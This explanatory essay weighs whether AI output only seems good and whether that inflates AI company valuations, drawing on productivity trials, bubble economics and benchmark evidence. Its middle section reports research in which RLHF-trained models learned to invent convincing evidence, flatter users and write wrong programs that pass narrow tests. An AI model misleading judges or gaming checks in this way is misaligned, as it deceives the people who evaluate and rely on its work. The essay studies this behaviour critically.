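# Are AI's abilities and market valuations overestimated because its output only seems good?

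## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

Large language models are computer programs that learn patterns from enormous quantities of text and then produce new text, including answers to questions, reports and computer code. They became widely known after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and investors have since put very large sums into the companies that build and run them. In November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised $81 billion in the biggest stock market debut on record and ended its first day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A week later the Bank of England warned that the financing behind the AI boom was making the global financial system more vulnerable to setbacks, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

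Some critics think AI's work looks better than it is, and that this fools the people who use it, the managers who pay for it and the investors who finance it. As a result, they argue, share prices have risen far above what the technology's future earnings will justify.

### The case as critics make it

The journalist Rogé Karma set out the argument at length in *Just How Bad Would an AI Bubble Be?* (The Atlantic, 2025). Karma began with an experiment by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Experienced programmers in the experiment thought AI had made them 20 percent faster, but they had worked about 20 percent slower with it. Karma attributed this to a "capability-reliability gap", meaning that AI systems can do an impressive range of tasks, but not as consistently as real work demands. The programmers had to check the AI's code and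 redo parts of it, which often took longer than writing it themselves.

The article then turned to the stock market. Seven technology companies had accounted for more than half of the growth of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since 2023. Investors were buying those shares, and the companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, because they believed AI would make workers far more productive and so raise profits. Programming suits AI unusually well, so if even programmers were not getting faster, that belief looked doubtful.

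Managers are a link between programmers' use of AI and the stock market. The economist Daron Acemoglu told The Atlantic that he hears from many companies that bosses are telling managers to use AI for a set share of their job to satisfy the board. Karma added that firms might even cut staff because they believed, as the programmers had, in a gain that did not exist.

Karma raised a bubble only as a possibility, warned against treating one experiment as the final word, and noted that coding tools had already become more reliable since the trial. That last caveat matters more now, because the trial that opens Karma's argument is evidence about the tools of early 2025. After a follow-up experiment, METR (2026) judged that programmers were probably getting more speed from AI in early 2026 than a year before, though its data were too distorted to show how much more.

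Gary Smith, an emeritus professor of economics at Pomona College in California, approaches the question through finance. In a Pomona College interview, *Economics Professor Gary Smith Warns About AI Bubble*, he described "story stocks", shares that people buy because there is a great story to tell about them. Those stories were once about bicycles and radios. Smith thinks they now come from fanciful claims about language models, such as the remark by Google's chief executive that they are "more profound than fire". People who buy story stocks largely ignore the company's income. They follow what Smith calls the Greater Fool Theory, paying a foolish price in the hope that a bigger fool will soon pay more.

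Smith also compares language models to Nigel Richards, a Scrabble player who has won French-language championships without understanding the words. Smith argues that the models similarly handle text without knowing what it means, so they cannot tell truth from falsehood, and the danger is that people will think them smarter than they are. The comparison is a little awkward for his argument because Richards does win. A model could likewise produce correct output, which is what customers pay for, without understanding it.

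Smith's position has also changed. In Mind Matters' *Yes, the AI Stock Bubble Is a Bubble* (2025), Smith wrote that language models, unlike the Internet, were not useful enough to bring in much revenue. Fifteen months later, in Mind Matters' *Speculation in Large Language Models* (2026), Smith expected them to stay and to change people's lives, and listed them with railroads, cars and the Internet as wonderful inventions that made poor investments. Smith still predicts a frightful crash, but now mostly for commercial reasons. Smith argues that the business needs a lot of capital, earns little or nothing, and gives no company a lasting advantage over its rivals. All of this could be true even if AI output were excellent.

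LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble Not the Apocalypse* argues that any AI-driven crisis will come from people overestimating what AI can do. American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) argues instead that investors deliberately engineered the boom in pursuit of record profits from selling shares to the public. If that is right, some of the most important people in the boom were never fooled about what AI can do.

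### Four propositions

In its strongest form the claim is a chain:

1. AI output looks better than it is.
2. The people who use it therefore overestimate how much they gain.
3. Companies buy AI, and investors finance it, on the strength of those estimates.
4. The prices of AI companies therefore exceed their fundamental value, roughly the worth today of the cash they will pay their owners.

Any step in this chain can fail. Users may notice flaws in the output, companies may run their own tests before buying, and investors may discount the enthusiasm they hear. Share prices can also be too high for reasons unrelated to the quality of the output, as in Smith's later argument. An experiment in which users overestimate their gains is therefore not enough to show that shares are overpriced, nor would a crash in share prices show that the output was bad.

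Bicycles are a case of a useful product with overpriced shares. The "safety bicycle" of the late nineteenth century was safer and cheaper than what came before, and its makers earned substantial profits. Riders had judged the bicycle correctly, but bicycle shares tripled in three months and then collapsed, as Smith recounts in Mind Matters. Jared Bernstein, formerly President Biden's chief economic adviser, similarly told Paul Krugman in *bubbel trubbel* (2026) that AI is probably a bubble and also likely to raise productivity significantly.

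Conversely, customers can overestimate a product without investors overvaluing its maker. Suppose an accountant pays $30 a month for an AI assistant and believes it saves ten hours a month, when it really saves two. If an hour of the accountant's time is worth $40, the true saving is $80, so the subscription would be worth buying even if the accountant knew the real figure. Investors who value the assistant's maker on the assumption that such customers will keep renewing have made no mistake, even though every customer overestimates the benefit fivefold.

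### What it means to gain from AI

Productivity is output relative to the work put in, usually output per hour. A clinic that treats 22 patients in the hours it once needed for 20 has become 10 percent more productive. A whole country's productivity changes little each year. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) puts the growth of American output per hour at roughly 3 percent a year during the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

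To say that AI raised someone's productivity is to compare what happened with what would have happened without AI, which is called the counterfactual. A programmer who finishes a job in three hours with AI can only guess how long it would have taken without it. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence of a gain, because the user may be sincere, and right that the work went well, but wrong about the counterfactual.

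METR (2026) encountered this difficulty when it surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI. Seven reported, on at least two measures, that AI made their work at least ten times as valuable. METR could inspect published work from two of the seven and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own employees, who know the research on such misjudgements, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR leaned weakly towards thinking their estimates were more accurate, but the employees may have overcorrected or had different work to do.

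The perceived gain is the improvement that users say AI gave them. The measured gain is the improvement found by comparing work done with AI to work done without it. The perception gap is the perceived gain minus the measured gain. In the experiment that Karma described, the programmers perceived a gain of 20 percent, but the measured gain was about minus 20 percent, so the perception gap was about 40 percentage points.

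Comparing people who use AI with people who do not can introduce a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out, or when the groups being compared differ systematically from each other. Keen and capable workers may take up AI first, and they would have outperformed their colleagues anyway. A controlled trial avoids this problem by assigning AI use at random. In METR's trials, programmers described each task in advance, and a random draw then decided whether they could use AI on it. Over many tasks, the hard and easy ones are split about equally between the two groups, so the average difference in time is due to AI. The tasks done without AI provide an estimate of the counterfactual.

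This protection covers only the tasks that are randomly assigned. In METR's later trial, many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and AI would probably have helped most with those tasks.

Chance also leaves some imbalance in any trial, so researchers report a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with their data. In its first trial, METR found that AI made tasks take 19 percent longer, with an interval from 2 to 39 percent, so the true slowdown could have been trivial or severe. If an interval includes both a slowdown and a speed-up, researchers can't tell whether AI helped or hurt.

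### Faster is not the same as more valuable

A speed gain is how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI. If a translator finishes a day's letters in two hours with AI instead of three without it, the speed gain is 50 percent. A value gain is how much AI increases the value of the work done in a given time. If the translator spends the spare hour on letters that nobody reads, the value gain is zero.

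The two differ because people change what they do once some of it takes less time. METR (2026) gives an example in a note on task substitution. A software engineer spends an eight-hour day writing documents and making code changes. Without AI, each document or code change takes an hour, and the engineer produces four of each. AI then halves the time for a code change, while a document takes as long as before. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and now produces four documents and eight code changes.

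The size of the speed gain depends on which list of tasks is used to measure it. The old list took eight hours and would now take six, a gain of 33 percent. The new list takes eight hours and would have taken twelve without AI, a gain of 50 percent. The gain in value falls between the two and depends on how much the extra code changes are worth without extra documents to go with them. METR illustrates this with a formula in which the value of a day's work is the square root of the number of documents multiplied by the number of code changes. Value then rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7, or 41 percent. In a second version of the example, a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, and the three figures differ much more.

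| Measure of the gain | Code changes 2 times as fast | Code changes 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Speed gain on the old list of tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Value gain | 41% | 124% |
| Speed gain on the new list of tasks | 50% | 200% |

An engineer in the right-hand column could truthfully report a 200 percent gain in speed, but an employer who budgeted for 200 percent more value would be badly wrong. Answers to the METR survey show the same pattern. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the medians on three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

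METR notes that the value gain is sure to lie between the two speed gains only if people know where AI speeds them up and divide their time to get the most value from it. The critics say users lack this knowledge. Someone who wrongly thinks AI is quick at a task may shift hours towards it and produce less value than before.

### Price, value and bubbles

The fundamental value of an asset is the present value of the cash it will pay its owners. In Mind Matters Smith explains the idea with farm animals: a dairy farmer compares the price of a cow to the value of the milk it will give. With a share, the milk is the money that the company will pay out. Money that arrives later counts for less, since money in hand today can earn a return in the meantime. If C₁, C₂ and so on are the payments in each coming year and r is the yearly return that investors require, then

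V = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

A share that pays $5 every year forever is worth $100 to investors who require a 5 percent return. If the payments start at $5 and grow by 2 percent a year, the same share is worth $5/(0.05 − 0.02), or about $167. Raising the growth forecast by 2 percentage points therefore raises the value by two thirds. Smith says that most AI companies' profits are distant and highly uncertain, if they exist at all. Forecasts of those profits therefore vary by much more than the forecasts in this example.

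Econlib's *What Are Bubbles?* includes the holder's expected sale price in the cash flows. Leaving that price out is safer for testing the critics' claim, because otherwise the value would include the hope of selling to someone who will overpay. Smith quotes a similar view from the investor John Burr Williams, that a pure investor would be content with the dividends even if the share never again sold for what it had cost.

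*What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (2025) documents how widely economists' definitions of a bubble differ. Brunnermeier (2008), in *Bubbles*, applies the word to prices that exceed fundamental value because the current owners believe they can resell at a higher price. The historian Charles Kindleberger, whom Smith follows, defined a bubble as a sharp price rise that attracts speculators who expect further rises. Both definitions depend on buyers hoping to resell, but the critics' argument does not. Investors who meant to hold their shares for life could also push prices too high if they had misjudged what AI does for its users. The claim is better served by a broader definition of a bubble as a period in which prices stand well above any reasonable estimate of fundamental value. Yahoo is the usual example. In 2000 its shares sold for 2,240 times its yearly earnings. By Smith's reckoning, that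 price made sense only if Yahoo matched Walmart's profits in 2001, doubled them in 2002, tripled them in 2003 and carried on like that indefinitely. The shares later lost 95 percent of their value.

"Any reasonable estimate" is a demanding standard, and economists who think they have met it can be embarrassed. In the same conversation with Krugman, the Harvard economist Jason Furman recalled calling Tesla a bubble in April 2017, when the market valued it above either Ford or General Motors although it made fewer than 100,000 cars. Its shares have since risen about 2,000 percent. Furman is also reluctant to call AI a bubble because a company with even a small chance of taking over much of the economy could justify a very high price today.

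## How AI output can win approval without being correct

Critics first argue that AI output looks better than it is. One reason to expect this is that developers train language models partly by rewarding answers people like.

### From ratings to a training target

A model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant. Developers commonly improve it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People first rate the model's answers, often by choosing the better of two. Asking people about every answer during training would cost too much, so developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict the ratings. They then adjust the language model over many rounds so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

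No step in this procedure looks up the correct answer. Suppose two answers give different deadlines for a tax form. The right one sounds hesitant, the wrong one cites a section of the tax code, and a rater with only a minute to decide prefers the one with the citation. The reward model learns to score citations highly, whether or not they are real, and the language model comes to produce more of them. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. The problem comes from the errors raters miss, since the ones they catch push the training the other way.

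The false approval rate is the share of wrong answers that judges accept as right. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 answers right, and judges accept 90 percent of the right answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones. They approve 65 answers, of which 69 percent are right. Further training then makes the wrong answers more convincing, and the false approval rate rises to 60 percent. Judges now approve 75 answers, of which only 60 percent are right, and the model still gets 50 right. Approvals would also have risen to 75 if the model had improved to 70 right answers and the false approval rate had stayed at 40 percent, so a developer who looks only at approval can't tell whether the model has become more accurate or just more convincing.

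| Out of 100 answers | At the start | Wrong answers become more convincing | More answers become right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Right answers approved | 45 | 45 | 63 |
| Wrong answers approved | 20 | 30 | 12 |
| All answers approved | 65 | 75 | 75 |
| Share of approved answers that are right | 69% | 60% | 84% |

Let p be the share of answers that are right, t the share of right answers that judges accept, and f the false approval rate. The share of all answers that judges approve is then

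A = pt + (1 − p)f

Getting more answers right raises A at the rate t − f, which measures how well judges tell right from wrong. If they can't tell at all, t equals f and more right answers don't raise A. Making wrong answers more convincing raises A at the rate 1 − p, the share of answers that are wrong, so it has little effect when almost every answer is already right. Both rates are 0.5 at the start of the example, so raising either p or f by one percentage point raises A by half a point.

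### An experiment and its failed replication

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a standard version of this training makes models more convincing without making them more correct. The study used two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to solve programming problems. For each question, the first model chose between two answers and argued for its choice.

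The team trained the question-answering model in two ways. One used a reward model that predicted people's verdicts on similar arguments. The other used a reward model that predicted the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for programming, so the team rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests that came with the problem. This imitated the human evaluators, who mostly wrote a few simple tests.

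The team then hired 35 people to judge answers and ten students with Python experience to judge programs. The first group had the passage and three minutes for each answer. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts, and they didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | False approval rate before RLHF | False approval rate after RLHF |
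|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the first reward, the judges ended up wrong 58.5 percent of the time, worse than tossing a coin. The model already invented evidence before RLHF, but some of it was nonsensical, and some arguments began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, the invented evidence was more plausible and the arguments were consistent. Wrong programs became harder to read but often passed every test the students wrote.

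Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the code behind these results. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), but the code cut them to 482 before they reached the model. For 86 to 88 percent of the questions, the remaining text did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received none of the passage, so they had almost no basis for scoring right answers above wrong ones, which means t was close to f in the formula. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model gave the same letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question.

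They then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, compared with about 50 percent after the original training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, it again learned to do little better than guess, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The harmful result therefore seems to have required both the older set-up and the missing text. Wen's team replied that the limits on information were deliberate, since real judges also lack information, but the original paper does not mention these limits.

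The replication also has gaps, because Chandna and colleagues reran only the Chatbot Arena version and used no human judges. They found a milder fault in the programming task, where the code cut short about 30 percent of the problem descriptions. They also accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead. The two papers suggest that models learn to persuade when the reward can't reflect correctness, and learn to be correct when it can and they have the information they need. Both papers studied models far weaker than those of late 2026, so their percentages don't measure the error rates of current products.

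Chandna and colleagues add that incentives to mislead have already affected commercial systems, and they attribute this to training on feedback from users rather than from paid raters. Users' feedback is risky because it can reward flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. A person who asks whether a business plan is sound usually hopes that it is, so they enjoy an answer that agrees and are unlikely to check it for mistakes. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were flattering, assertive or long.

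### Whether readers can tell right answers from wrong ones

The false approval rate would matter less if users could sense when an answer was doubtful. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 301 Americans could do this. Each participant saw 40 questions from either exams or trivia quizzes, along with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers also extracted the probability the model assigned to each answer, which users don't normally see.

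On the exam questions, people generally thought the models were more accurate than they were, and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants gave the right one the higher probability of being correct about 59 or 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 percent of the time. The models therefore contained useful information about their own reliability that readers did not receive.

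In a second experiment that varied the explanations, longer ones made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Wording such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence, and when the team looked only at cases where the wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer, people judged the answers more accurately. Developers could therefore reduce some of this overconfidence by changing how models express doubt.

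That did not help participants answer the exam questions themselves, because most lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overruled the model, their answers were right 33 percent of the time, while the model's were right 39 percent of the time. But the team chose questions that the models answered correctly only 50 to 63 percent of the time, and told participants in the trivia experiment not to look anything up. An employee with a search engine and some experience of the subject should do better.

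*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models than that experiment did, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were told to persuade. In written conversations about British policy, AI shifted people's agreement by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and researched them in advance. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, talking to AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

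AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters mainly because it said more. Its replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they had read was inaccurate.

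This experiment is indirect evidence about ordinary AI work, because policy opinions can't be marked right or wrong, office assistants usually aren't told to persuade, and some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders. The persuasive effect also fell from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, though this may matter less for a product that people consult every day. The experiment still shows that people remain bad at screening claims from much more capable models.

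### Polished but empty work

People often pass AI output on to others. An employee may save an hour by having AI write a report that a colleague then spends two hours trying to understand. Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, has complained about people sending coworkers unreviewed AI output, as Southern (2026) reports in *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers*.

Researchers at Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp use the name "workslop" for AI-generated material that passes for good work but does little to move a task forward, as MacLellan (2025) reported in Fortune. In August and September 2025 they surveyed 1,150 American desk workers. Forty percent had encountered workslop in the past month, and respondents said they spent just under two hours on each instance, according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025). The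 researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month, and at more than $9 million a year for a large organisation.

BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"* estimates that workslop costs a company with 10,000 employees $9 million a year. That total is consistent with the $186 monthly figure only if the $186 applies to the 40 percent of employees who receive workslop, since $186 a month for every employee would total $22 million a year.

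A larger problem is that the survey doesn't establish what would have happened without AI. *Is there an AI workslop problem?* (Collins, 2025) points out that people sent each other bad documents long before AI, and that those who now send workslop might have sent something equally poor without it. The survey also asked only about unhelpful AI work, so it can't show whether AI helped or hurt overall. Judging by BetterUp's own figures, the net loss is probably smaller than the headline figure. Dealing with an instance of workslop took about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work properly. If somebody had to do that work anyway, the company lost those 20 minutes plus the time the sender spent, rather than two hours.

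The survey answers are also weak evidence. Respondents had to guess whether a colleague had used AI, and the question told them that workslop might be overly long, "fancy" or different in tone from usual. One in ten said they saw colleagues who sent them workslop as more capable and intelligent, which Collins took as a sign of careless answering. Estimates of how many people send workslop depend heavily on how the question is worded. Axios reports that 18 percent of AI users admitted sending unhelpful or low-quality AI content, while BetterUp reports that 53 percent of workers admitted that at least some of what they send may be workslop. According to RNZ's *What is workslop?*, one of the researchers thinks even 53 percent is probably too low.

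A further difficulty for the critics' claim is that people can report only the workslop they recognise as bad, so the survey doesn't measure how often bad work passes for good. Lockey and Gillespie (2025) come closer to answering that question in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*. They found that 66 percent of employees who use AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it, though doing so once would be enough to count. They also describe a report for which the Australian government agreed to pay the consulting firm Deloitte A$440,000. It contained several AI-generated errors, and the firm apologised.

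Other surveys asked people about correcting the AI output they use themselves. Quartz reported that in a survey of 3,200 employees by the software company Workday, 85 percent said AI saved them one to seven hours a week. About 37 percent of the time saved went to correcting and rewriting poor output, so someone who saved five hours would keep a little over three. Workday (2026) blamed the rework on "generic tools", but it sells business software and has a commercial interest in that explanation.

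Zapier, which sells automation software, found that workers spend about 4.5 hours a week cleaning up AI output, yet only 1 percent said AI made them less productive, according to Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week*. These workers clearly know the output has flaws, but they may still misjudge whether AI saves them time overall, because they are estimating both the time saved and the time lost.

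People also can't easily tell how much time to spend checking AI work. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, points out that people usually know when something they are making is good enough, but not when they have checked AI work enough, because they don't know whether an error exists, where it might be or what it would look like. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, concludes from this that AI is more trouble than it is worth. That goes too far, since the effort of checking has to be weighed against the time saved.

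### When persuasion stops working

Users quickly notice some errors, such as a spreadsheet formula that returns an error message or a program that won't start, and even a confident explanation won't keep their approval for long. But a mistaken sales forecast might go unnoticed for a year, and by then people can blame the miss on other causes. Senders also have a reason to check work before passing it on, because colleagues who spot bad work may think less of them. About half of the people in the workslop survey saw the sender as less creative, capable and reliable.

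Expertise also helps, but only to a limited extent. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The students in the study by Wen and colleagues were experienced in Python and could run the code, yet they accepted nearly half of the wrong programs that the model wrote after RLHF. They had only ten minutes for each program, and experts with more time would presumably catch more errors.

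Developers can also change what they reward. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. But an automatic check is not enough if it is too narrow. In their main experiment, they rewarded the programming model using automatic tests, and it learned to write incorrect programs that passed simple tests. A machine-checked proof leaves much less room for this, because a computer verifies every step and elegant prose doesn't affect the result. Nobody has a comparable check for a strategy memo, so readers still have to judge its quality themselves.

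## What AI can do when the result is checked independently

If AI were only good at seeming capable, it would fail at tasks where wrong answers are rejected however convincing they look. Machine-checked proofs are the clearest test of this.

### How a proof checker works

Most published proofs leave out routine steps, and human referees decide whether the gaps are harmless. Lean, a programming language that mathematicians use to check proofs, removes the need for that judgement. The author writes the theorem and the proof in Lean's formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed rules, and Lean rejects the proof if any step fails.

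A well-known false proof that 2 equals 1 makes a good example. Let a and b be equal numbers other than zero.

1. a = b
2. a² = ab (multiply both sides by a)
3. a² − b² = ab − b² (subtract b²)
4. (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b) (factorise)
5. a + b = b (cancel a − b)
6. 2b = b, and so 2 = 1

A hurried reader may miss the mistake in line 5, which cancels the factor a − b even though it is zero. Lean's rule for cancelling a factor requires a proof that the factor isn't zero. No such proof is possible here, so Lean stops with an error, however confidently the author explains the step.

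People still have to check that the formal theorem means what its author says, since a mistake in a definition can turn a hard theorem into a trivial one. Checking the statement usually takes much less work than checking the proof, because even a theorem whose proof runs to hundreds of pages may be stated in one.

Readers also have to check which claims Lean covered. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's smooth structure, which is roughly what mathematicians need to do calculus on a space. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean checked that one counterexample exists, but OpenAI's six papers also claim that there are infinitely many. The *OpenAI Math Collection*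 (2026) lists 188 papers that an unreleased OpenAI model produced, and marks the groups of results that have a Lean proof. For the rest, readers have to rely on human judgement, and OpenAI warns that some of those results "could have issues".

### Problems that AI settled in autumn 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or whether its speed can become infinite, which they call blowup. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Its AI took 88 hours to solve a problem that had been open for 90 years, according to Walla's *פריצת דרך או משחק מלוכלך?* (2026). In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, with much help from AI, proved that blowup can happen without any outside force. A computer can check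 both proofs.

Walla also reported a dispute over credit. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about the pair's unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. Lean can't settle the dispute because it checks whether a theorem is true, not where the ideas came from. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI's model did less of the thinking than the headline suggests, though it still produced a correct proof.

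In November 2026 OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns polytopes, the equivalents of polygons and polyhedra in any number of dimensions. A cube has six faces and three dimensions, and 6 − 3 = 3 edges are enough to walk from any corner to any other. Hirsch asked whether n − d edges are always enough for a polytope with n faces and d dimensions. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a polytope that needs about 5 percent more. Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial in n and d, such as n²d, is always enough, and OpenAI proved that no polynomial is always enough.

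Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an online project in 2010 in which mathematicians worked together to try to settle the conjecture. Some specialists expected it to be true and others false, and most would not have bet either way, according to Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, so they had no favoured answer that an AI could have flattered them by confirming. Huiberts, who works on the subject, accepted OpenAI's result without looking at the proof, because it came with a Lean certificate. This was reasonable because Lean had already checked the proof, though an expert accepting AI work unread would normally be a good example of the critics' complaint.

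Huiberts also thinks the result has little practical use. It concerns the simplex method, a standard way of finding the cheapest or most profitable plan under a set of limits, which in theory moves along the edges of a polytope. Companies' software takes shortcuts that the theory leaves out. The smallest polytope in OpenAI's construction has about 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, a figure Huiberts got from an AI model. So AI can do excellent mathematics that no customer would pay for, and investors need to know both what it can do and who would pay for it.

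### Tests scored by outcome

Other tests also give models little credit for sounding convincing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. The hardest set, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems with definite answers. A program compares the model's final answer with the known one, so plausible working gets no marks. The test is weaker than a machine-checked proof because a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning and still get full marks. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026, according to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent.

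Epoch also has models play Slay the Spire, a strategy video game. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game at all to winning more than 90 percent of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, the best model won 20 percent of runs, while top human players win an estimated 85 percent. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help.

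AI couldn't do any of this if its ability were only apparent. But people mostly pay for other kinds of work, and strength in mathematics doesn't guarantee strength elsewhere. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's combined index of mathematics tests but scored 164 on the matching index for software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

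### Why a high score can overstate usefulness

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for programming, contains 500 real bugs from twelve popular Python software projects. The model receives the code and a description of the bug, and must write a fix. Automatic tests then run the repaired program to check the fix.

Epoch AI points out that most of these bugs are simple and come from a small number of well-known projects. A company's private code may be far messier. The original fixes are also public, so a model's training text may have included them. In that case, its score could overstate how well it would fix bugs it hasn't seen before.

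New questions are one way to check for this problem. Slay the Spire is almost ten years old and models know a lot about it, so Epoch tried its 2026 sequel. GPT-6 Astra won 35 percent of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with 17 percent in the original. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so this doesn't mean that unfamiliarity helped. But Mantell and Stewart note that the result makes it unlikely that the model was only repeating what it had read.

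Some faults in benchmarks make models look worse than they are. In an analysis of coding evaluations, OpenAI found tests so strict that they could reject a correct solution, because programmers had written them to confirm one particular fix. METR, which ran the programmer trials described earlier, looked for this problem in 27 SWE-bench issues and found only one where the tests had rejected good code.

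METR was mainly interested in the opposite error, bad code that passes. In 2026 it recruited four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 fixes that five AI models had written for three SWE-bench projects, along with 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before. METR didn't tell them which were which.

The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human fixes, even though all of them had gone into the real software. METR used this rate as its baseline, so a model whose work they accepted on 34 percent of tasks would score 34/68, or 50 percent. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

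Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem, and some broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Maintainers care about this because somebody will have to understand and change the code later, and an automatic test can't measure how hard that will be. Bad code can therefore pass a test without anyone being misled by how good it looks. The maintainers were more likely than the tests to catch bad code, but they were less consistent, and they worked without some of the automatic checks they normally use.

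The study doesn't show that AI was incapable of writing acceptable code, because each model had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally receive comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the rejected solutions. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

A later test suggests that newer models still have this problem. In June 2026 the AI company Cognition published FrontierCode, which uses criteria written by senior maintainers to judge whether a project would accept a model's code. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4 percent on the hardest tasks, according to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026). That figure can't be compared with METR's, because Cognition chose those tasks for their difficulty.

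### Whole projects judged by people

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as an animated advertisement, a floor plan or the design of a ring. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported a best rate of 2.5 percent.

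Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of this rise came from a better set-up. The models now had more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours for each project, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it accepted it or the money ran out. The usual budget was $50 a project, but Fable 5 had $150 because it costs more to run. Even so, a sixfold rise in under a year is fast, and anyone who dismissed AI because of the first figure would now be badly out of date, although Fable 5 still failed on about five projects out of six.

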